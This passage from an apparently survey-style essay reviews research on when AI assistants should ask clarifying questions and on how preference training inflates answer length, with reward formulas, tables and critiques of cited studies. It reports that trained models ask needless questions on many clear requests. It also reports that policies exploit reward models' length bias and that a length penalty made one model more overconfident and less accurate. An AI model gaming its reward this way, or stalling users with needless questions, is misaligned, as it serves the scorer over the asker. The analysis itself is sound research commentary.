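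If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is about 1.1, and the method multiplies this by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero. In an example from PACIFIC, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?", gets no new information and answers incorrectly. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

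On 1,952 PACIFIC questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 for accuracy. Before this stage of training, the same model scored 0.581 and never asked a clarifying question. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions, but only 17% when trained without the bonus. When trained without the information gain, it asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate (0.700 against 0.768).

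The model also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The training also departs from the decision rule, because it rewards the model for asking about every ambiguous question, even when a sentence covering both years would have been enough. Neither reward depends on whether the user wanted "just the number" or the whole table. Li and colleagues report a single training run with simulated users, so the exact figures may not be stable.

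### Questions from agents that use tools

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for agents that handle simulated customer-service requests. They trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide after each action whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to the customer's true goal, so not asking gets zero and a distracting question can get a negative reward. The uncertainty is about what the customer wants the agent to do, which is closer to uncertainty about what a request means than about how much to answer.

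Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked about 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps in total, because some agents took fewer wrong steps. The gain came mostly from the 50 airline tasks, where an improvement of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent.

Asking more questions did not reliably help. Before training, the same small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent did slightly worse than with no clarifier (14.9% against 15.4%). When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges fill the agent's context with distracting material.

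One agent also received the customer's full goal at the start, which should make clarification unnecessary. It succeeded on only 18% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when it had the vague request and no clarifier. Missing information therefore explained few of that agent's failures.

### Answering well after the reply

Asking a good question is of little use if the assistant then gives the wrong answer. In May 2026, Su and Healey trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on PACIFIC conversations. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous questions. Afterwards, they chose correctly between asking and answering in about 70% of ambiguous cases. But even when they chose correctly, only 28% of one model's final answers and 18% of the other's were correct.

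Su and Healey conclude that the remaining bottleneck is answering after clarification. Their figures probably overstate this, since a model that asked the wrong clarifying question was told "irrelevant" but still got credit for deciding to ask. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from poor clarifying questions. CIGAsk's more accurate answers after asking don't show whether the conclusion is right, because that average includes all the clear questions that needed no clarification.

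In the earlier example, the decision rule favored asking because the reply always led to the right kind of answer. If the reply leads to the right kind of answer only 80% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 1.0 to 1.58, and the assistant would do better to give the long answer straight away. In this example, asking is better than guessing only if the reply leads to the right kind of answer at least 86% of the time.

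This step may be easier when the assistant is unsure how much to say. If the user replies "just the steps, please", the assistant has to shorten an answer it could already write, but if the user replies "as of December 2019", it has to find a new figure in a table. None of these studies measured whether assistants then keep to the amount the user chose.

### What a question costs the user

The main objection to clarifying questions is that they annoy people and hand work back to them. Someone who delegates a task presumably wants to stop thinking about it, and a question interrupts whatever they have turned to. Some participants in Huang and colleagues' chatbot study said they would choose an immediate answer when in a hurry. Developers also write rules about when an agent should pause for its user.

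*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burden of a question into the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay while the task waits. In the paper's mathematical model, several agents work for one person who checks in only occasionally. An agent can look for the missing information in old records, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

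Searching first spares the person a question, but it becomes less promising with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a 60% chance that a search finds it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two, so the agent should soon stop looking and ask. If the agent has other work to do while it waits for a reply, it can be better off asking earlier, because the wait delays its work less.

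Each question also delays the answers to the other agents' questions. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for this delay reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The fixed cost of 1 per question in the example above is therefore a simplification. The same question is a minor interruption in the middle of a chat but wastes hours if an agent sits idle overnight waiting for the reply.

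The best evidence against the objection comes from a preregistered experiment with real users by M R and colleagues. Seventy-six people completed 456 rounds in which they described a picture so that an AI system could recreate it. In each round, an assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop earlier. The assistant was an ordinary open model in half the rounds and, in the other half, the same model after training to recover details that simulated users had left out.

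| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

The recreated pictures also matched the originals better after training. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words. This suggests that some of the annoyance people associate with clarifying questions comes from bad questions.

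The experiment doesn't show that people prefer questions to an immediate attempt, since both assistants asked questions in every round. The researchers also didn't measure how tiring or irritating the questions were. Participants could look at the target picture the whole time, so they could always answer, and the uncertainty was about missing details of the content.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) compared an assistant that asks clarifying questions with one that answers at once, using programming requests. In about 80% of cases, raters preferred the final answers from the assistant that asked. The study was small and didn't measure annoyance, so it supports the claim that asking can improve an answer but can't show whether the improvement was worth the interruption.

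An asker may not know how to answer a question about how much she wants, which is another problem that none of these experiments tested. A novice asked "Do you want a quick backup or the full guide?" may choose the quick one because she doesn't know that the guide covers automatic backup. A more specific question would help, such as "Do you need one backup now, or should your phone back up by itself from now on?" But in asking this, the assistant has already told her about automatic backup, the most important thing she was missing. It could just as easily have put the steps for a manual backup before the question and let her choose.

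## Why preference training lengthens answers

Training an assistant on people's choices between answers tends to make it long-winded, though few developers want that. Raters compare two answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and training then changes the assistant in whatever way raises the score the reward model gives its answers. A preference for length can enter at any of these steps, and even a slight one in the raters' choices can have a large effect on the trained assistant's answers.

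Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 56% of the time, for whatever reason. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned only this from their choices would score the longer answer about 0.24 higher. The advantage is small, but it is available on every question, and writing more is easier than being right more often. If the score keeps rising with length, training will keep lengthening the answers until something else stops it.

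### From a slight preference to much longer answers

The best-known evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which tracked answer length throughout preference training, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, with upvotes deciding which is better. RLCD contains pairs of chatbot replies, written by a model under instructions that made one reply better than the other. The researchers used 100,000 pairs from Stack and 40,000 from RLCD.

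| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

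On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the raters' choices nearly 56% of the time, and the reward model matched them only about six percentage points more often. But the reward model's scores closely tracked length, and the assistant's answers more than doubled in length after training.

The last row is based on comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT their scores hardly differed, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The 2% of the gain not explained by length is an unreliable estimate, because few answers after training were as short as those before it. In a run that kept the model closer to its starting point, that share was 15%.

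Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confident the reward model was about each pair of answers. In most pairs, it gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Where it was confident, it tended to score the longer answer higher, including in most of the pairs it got badly wrong. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn from choices that are otherwise hard to predict.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer contains:

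$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Judges simulated with OpenAI models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions per dataset.

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
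| Trained with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the ordinary one. Perhaps preference training had taught these models little except length, or perhaps the judges themselves rewarded length, which the researchers acknowledge is possible. The last row complicates both explanations. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model was longer on average than the answers from length-only training but won less often, so the judges weren't responding to length alone. Training also penalised the model for straying far from its original way of writing, which would discourage repetition. The researchers suspect the model therefore reached its length target by being more descriptive.

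In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found that longer answers tended to score higher. They examined 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues report that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets. They also gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also made the answers of three Tülu 2 models between 39% and 45% longer.

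### Model judges and human raters

Developers who replace human raters with a model judge can introduce the judge's preference for longer answers into training. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) generated 100 answers to each of three writing requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and had GPT-4 choose between pairs of them. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

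The longer blog posts may have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with those of human raters in Anthropic's data. GPT-4 usually agreed with raters who had chosen the longer answer, but its error rate was about 33 percentage points higher when they had chosen the shorter one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was about 43 points. This measure counts any disagreement with the rater as an error, but each pair had only one rater, so some choices of the shorter answer were probably mistakes that GPT-4 was right to reject.

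People in that dataset also leaned towards longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model raters on multilingual data and found that both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more than models. So it isn't clear that model judges generally favour longer answers more than the people they replace do.

### Whether raters are paying for content

A longer answer often contains more of what a rater wants, in which case choosing it is reasonable. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting an answer's quality into *desirability* and *information mass*:

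$$\text{Quality} \propto \text{Desirability} + \text{Information mass}$$

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is how much the answer conveys, which the researchers estimated using conditional entropy.

They tested the split on GPT-4's answers to 805 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating an answer three times, which triples its length without adding information, made it lose to the original more often than it won. Longer answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so the judge was not choosing by length alone.

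The researchers then asked GPT-4 for concise answers that kept to the most important points, and for detailed ones that covered everything relevant. Twenty-five technology workers who knew language models well also compared both kinds with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Win rate against ordinary answers | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% |

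People rejected the concise answers even more often than GPT-4 did, which is fairly strong evidence that longer answers are preferred partly for their content. It also suggests that raters dislike losing material more than they like gaining it, since detailed answers were preferred to ordinary ones by a much smaller margin.

But information mass counts everything an answer conveys, including what the asker can't use. Mentioning the 21-day temporary backup would increase the information mass of an answer to the novice who is keeping their phone, for example. The raters also hadn't made the requests themselves, so they only had to judge the answers, not use them. When one request asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 picked an answer with more than 575 words of reasoning, while people picked a much shorter one.

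### Why counting can't settle the cause

In natural data, length, effort and content rise together. Someone who puts effort into a StackExchange answer probably checks it, adds an example and mentions an exception that people often miss, all of which take words. If that answer gets the most upvotes, we can't tell from the data whether readers rewarded the care, the example or the length. A correlation of 0.72 between reward and length is ambiguous for the same reason, since even a perfect reward model would produce a positive correlation if the longer answers in its data were usually better.

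Changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone avoids this problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rewrite answers this way, but rewriting has side effects, such as corrected typos. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. If the side effects are the same in both directions and their contributions to the score are additive, they cancel out. The researchers found that leading reward models could look substantially different under this method than in a plain comparison of average scores.

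In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to make answers wordier and collected three human votes on each pair they sampled. Models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The study's main correlations, −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences, aren't specific to length because they are averages over five features, including jargon, flattery and vagueness.

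Even these rewrites don't isolate length completely. In the paper's example, a short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version is very wordy, but it also adds mentions of jogging, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. It is hard to add words without adding information, so a judge who prefers the longer version may prefer it for the added details.

### Wordiness when a model is unsure

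Models may also write more when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long and told them to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. Any reply over three tokens counted as verbose. One such reply was "Pistacia has more species", where "Pistacia" alone would have given the same wrong answer.

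Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose replies across five datasets, 13.62%, while GPT-4o averaged 29.39%. The paper's headline figure of 50.40% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset of questions about books and films. The highest reported average, 74.19% for Mistral 7B, seems to be an error, because the five rates listed for that model average about 54%.

Verbose replies contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer on average, and the four models whose uncertainty the researchers measured were less certain when they wrote more. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because, when no informative first word stands out, the model starts with a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then has to finish the sentence.

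The link between uncertainty and length can't be the whole explanation for long answers. It concerns a few extra tokens on questions with very short answers, and harder questions could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words. Preference training may also be partly responsible for the link, if raters have rewarded replies that list several possibilities. Still, Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, which is more worrying given that the longer replies in these tests were more often wrong.

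### Newer reward models can lean the other way

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) reported that several leading reward models had come to penalise length. The researchers gave five reward models a choice between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in the other, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher.

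| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when both solutions were about the same length. It seemed good at maths only when the correct solution was much longer. The four newer models could usually tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but making the correct solution longer lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

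It is reasonable to score a correct solution lower when it has been padded from 171 words to 477. But the AllenAI model put a wrong solution above a padded correct one 44% of the time, when a pupil would be much better off with the padded correct one. The small language model that wrote the longer versions may have muddled some of the steps, which would make the drop look worse than it is.

After this result, we can't say that reward models favour length in general. Whether a model rewards or penalises length depends on the model, its training data and what the extra words contain. The result doesn't establish that newer reward models generally prefer short answers, because the test covered only school maths solutions lengthened on purpose. On RewardBench2, a broader test, the Skywork Llama model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with DeBERTa's 0.61. A reward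 model can penalise padding and still score longer answers higher on average, if longer answers in ordinary data are more often good.

An assistant can also learn to write longer answers without a learned reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that answers grew longer in training that scored them against rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of these criteria. Longer answers did not tend to meet more of the criteria about leaving things out. The rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints, which makes omissions disqualifying and brevity optional, would presumably also encourage longer answers.

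### Model judges in 2026

Recent results on model judges conflict, partly because the extra text in the longer answers differs between tests. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. When the longer answer added only filler, Claude and GPT-4o marked it down. The behaviour of those two judges largely fits the split between desirability and information.

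*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and measured a length bias below 0.011 for each. It warns against generalising from this result because it used only one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring the bias.

A November 2026 study seems to support that warning. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won about 57%.

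Much of that advantage therefore depended on the difference in length, but the judges may still have been right, because fourteen words can hold another finding from the article that a reader might want. Zarei and colleagues collected no human choices, so their figures show how consistently the judges behaved but not which summaries were better.

### What the rater can't see

In most of these comparisons, the judge didn't know who was asking or why, so couldn't tell which answer was proportionate. For the phone-backup question, a rater might sensibly choose an answer that covers the traveller, the novice and the office manager, much as the barista named two drinks. The rater also has more time to read the extra paragraphs than a traveller in a boarding queue. Even careful raters who don't prefer long answers could therefore teach an assistant to write more than most askers want.

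*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) found that adding missing context to underspecified requests could change how often one model beat another and even reverse their ranking.

Missing context can also make answers too short. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary preference training gives too little weight to strong needs when it combines the choices of people with different needs. Its example is students from low-income families who badly need to hear about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid that most other students have no use for.

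The same could happen to the warning that work phones follow different backup rules. Suppose the warning takes every asker five seconds to read and saves one in ten of them an hour. If each asker chose between an answer with the warning and the same answer without it, nine in ten would choose the answer without it, and a reward model fitted to those choices would score the answer with the warning about 2.2 lower. Training would then remove a warning that saves the average asker nearly six minutes.

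## Training methods and what each one changes

Developers have many ways to stop preference training from rewarding length, but an assistant trained on an unbiased reward may still write more or less than a particular asker wants to read. Removing the length bias corrects the same error in every score, but fitting an answer to a request takes information about that request.

Suppose an assistant could make ten one-sentence points in reply to a question, with values to the asker of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. On the same scale, the effort of reading each sentence is 4 for a hurried asker and 0.5 for a studious one. The hurried asker should get six sentences, because the seventh is worth only the effort of reading it, and the studious asker should get all ten. A biased reward model, however, scores each sentence at its value plus 0.5.

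A penalty of 0.5 per sentence would exactly cancel the bias. But the assistant would still write all ten sentences for everybody, because each would still have a positive score. It would drop only padding, meaning worthless sentences that the bias had rewarded. To suit an asker, the penalty must also cover the burden of reading each sentence, which raises it to 4.5 for the hurried asker and 1 for the studious one. The table shows what each asker loses compared with the answer that suits them best.

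| Penalty per sentence | Sentences written | Hurried asker loses | Studious asker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2.75 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

At a penalty of 4.5, the studious asker misses four sentences worth 10 in total and saves only 2 in reading effort. At a penalty of 1, the hurried asker uses 16 in effort to read those four sentences. A penalty of 2.75, which covers the bias and the average reading effort, is a decent compromise if the two askers are equally common, but it gives neither of them the right answer. A uniform penalty suits everyone only if the bias and the reading effort are the same for all requests.

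### A length term in preference training

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to charge for length in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to subtract a penalty from. They start from the usual goal of preference training, which is to find the assistant $\pi$ that earns the most reward $r$ without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then subtract $\alpha$ for every token in the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

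$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the assistant closer to the starting model. The best assistant multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its net reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

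Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels from the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the assistant can learn from the raters' choices directly:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

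where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. Before any training, the length term alone gives the rater's choice a probability of 62%, so there is less left to explain and the first update is about a quarter weaker than in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the update is about a quarter stronger.

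This early work used a small model, with 2.8 billion parameters. The answers raters chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, while adding the length term kept answers close in length to the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, the term did not significantly change how often the answers won when GPT-4 judged them. The gains of nearly 20% that Park and colleagues report come from comparing runs with equal average length. Ordinary DPO could match the shorter length only with a much larger $\beta$, which also limited what else it learned.

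Other methods from 2024 change how DPO adds up its implicit reward. That reward is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can collect a high total from many small gains. A length-normalised reward takes the average instead:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 in a 200-token answer and by 0.04 in a 50-token answer, the sums are 4 and 2 (leaving out $\beta$), which favours the long answer, while the averages favour the short one. SimPO uses a per-token average but drops the starting model from the formula. SamPO keeps the starting model and samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute the same number, a technique that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls down-sampling. Averaging removes an advantage that long answers get from summing, but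 it doesn't penalize them for taking longer to read.

### Fitting the length effect and subtracting it

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves training alone and corrects the scores of a finished reward model. From a batch of scored answers, it estimates $f(|y|)$, the score that the model tends to give answers of about that length, and subtracts it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(|y|)$$

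Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into the reward model. They first train it in the ordinary way and let it pick up the bias. A small second network, which sees only an answer's length, then learns to predict the reward model's scores. Finally the two take turns. For eight steps the small network improves its predictions, and for the next eight the reward model trains on

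$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r,\hat r)|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for matching raters' choices. The second is the size of the correlation between the reward $r$ and the small network's prediction $\hat r$, so the loss is lower when the reward is hard to predict from length.

The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too low for short answers and too high for long ones. After the correction, the reward model was more accurate on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer, less accurate where they had chosen the longer one, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues note that raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a biased model gets some of its accuracy from preferring length.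 That is a fair defence, although the correction can't identify which of those longer answers raters chose for their content.

Averaging over all requests creates another problem because it combines two sources of the link between length and score. Some requests get longer answers than others, and answers to the same request also vary in length. Training compares answers to the same request, so only the second source affects what the assistant learns. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested post-hoc calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, calibration reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual requests, the four strongest reward models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. On school maths, all five ended up favouring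 longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before.

### When a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

The same paper, from May 2026, also trained an assistant with an explicit penalty to see what else would change. The assistant was Llama 3.2 3B, and the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is 0, 4 or 8. The researchers ran each setting four times using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the assistant writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

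| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the training a success. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and trivia accuracy didn't change, so the penalty probably caused both changes.

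The explanation in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but", and reward models tend to score the more confident wording higher. A length penalty could also increase flattery. Among 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, flattery didn't increase significantly in the training runs.

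This result comes from one small model and one reward model, and a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may be harsher than a developer would choose. The check it suggests takes little effort, but few researchers have done it. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper included a measurement of how confident the model became after training. The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can show whether a bias has gone or moved, even if the true quality of every answer is known, so the developer has to look at what the assistant writes after training.

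Length bias can also be corrected through the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee train the reward model on pairs of answers designed so that content and wordiness don't rise together. This could make the reward model better at recognising padding, but the hurried and studious askers would still get the same ten sentences.

### Letting the request set the weight

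Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the importance of length vary with the request. Their reward model has three parts on top of a shared language model:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Training pushes $\ell$ to rise with length and $q$ to be uncorrelated with it. The weight $p$ depends only on the prompt, and the model learns it from raters' choices. The model can therefore learn that raters tend to prefer longer answers for some kinds of request but not for others.

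They tested this on the WebGPT comparisons, sorting pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. They compared it with two earlier methods: balancing the training data by length, and Odin, which also separates length from quality but has no weight that depends on the prompt.

| | Ordinary reward model | Balanced data | Odin | Weight set by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
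| Errors on length-neutral pairs | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Errors on length-sensitive pairs | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Length of answers after training | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |

The uniform corrections fixed many errors on the neutral pairs but more than doubled the errors on the others, as the ten-sentence example suggests a single penalty would. With GPT-4o as the judge, the assistant trained with the prompt-dependent weight beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time. Odin's assistant lost slightly more often than it won.

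The category names make the sorting sound more informative than it is. Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, apparently by whether the longer one had won, and not by what the request called for. The 64% error rate for a model that favours longer answers makes sense if the shorter answer won in most of the neutral pairs. The weight also reflects how well length predicts a rater's choice, which is different from the effort the asker spends reading. Since the weight depends only on the prompt, the traveller, the novice and the office manager would all get the same weight for "How do I back up my phone?"

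### Stated lengths and curated examples

It is easier to train an assistant to follow a length that the user states. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) introduced a way to make the training data from existing preference pairs. Suppose raters preferred a 180-word answer to an 80-word one. If the researchers add a 100-word limit to the prompt, the preference reverses because the longer answer breaks the limit. If both answers meet the limit, the original preference stands. From 3,200 pairs, the researchers made 5,954 with stated limits, and the preference is reversed in more than a thousand of these.

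*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on such pairs broke limits much less often and did no worse on ordinary tasks. It also reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 often broke limits, but those models are long out of date. The training teaches an assistant to follow a numerical limit, but most askers don't give one.

A separate model could supply the target length. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) trained one to predict an answer's length from the question, using the lengths of reference answers, and put the prediction in the prompt as a limit. *ACE-RL* (2025), a paper on long-form writing, uses a model to predict a range of acceptable lengths from an instruction and a checklist of its requirements. The range is given in multiples of 100 words, which is fine for an essay but too coarse to distinguish a 20-word answer from a 90-word one. Either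 prediction could serve as a training target, but a predictor trained on reference answers also learns any excess length they contain.

Another option is to choose the examples that a model learns from. If they are short for short tasks and long for long ones, the model should learn to vary its answers in the same way. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (June 2026) tests the first half of this idea on small models that answer questions about images. The company trained pairs of models that differed only in whether it had curated their training data to be concise and correct. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on curated data averaged 32.5 tokens per answer and got 69.1% right, while its counterpart averaged 59.6 tokens and got 54.9% right.

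Curation changed both the length and the correctness of the examples, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that brevity made the model better. At equal length, the curated models were still ahead by about 17.6 percentage points. The image caption results are more relevant to proportionate answers because a caption can leave things out. At 2 billion parameters, captions became 59% shorter, yet they covered slightly more of what they should have mentioned and contained 19% fewer references to things that weren't there. The number of false claims per character stayed about the same, so the curated captions seem to have had fewer errors because they were shorter.

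Most of the tests had a single correct answer, and the curated 4-billion-parameter model's median answer was three tokens long. The study shows that a model can learn brevity from its data, but not that the same model would write two pages when someone needed a policy.

### Reasoning that the user doesn't have to read

Many recent training methods adjust length to the difficulty of a question, but they mostly adjust the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Products often hide or collapse this reasoning. The user waits for it and may pay for it but doesn't have to read it, so shortening it saves time and money without making the answer any more proportionate.

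*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only what a model writes after it has reached the right answer. If $L(y)$ is the length of the full text and $L(y_{\text{first}})$ is its length up to the first correct answer, the reward for a correct response is

$$R = R_C - \lambda\,\frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}$$

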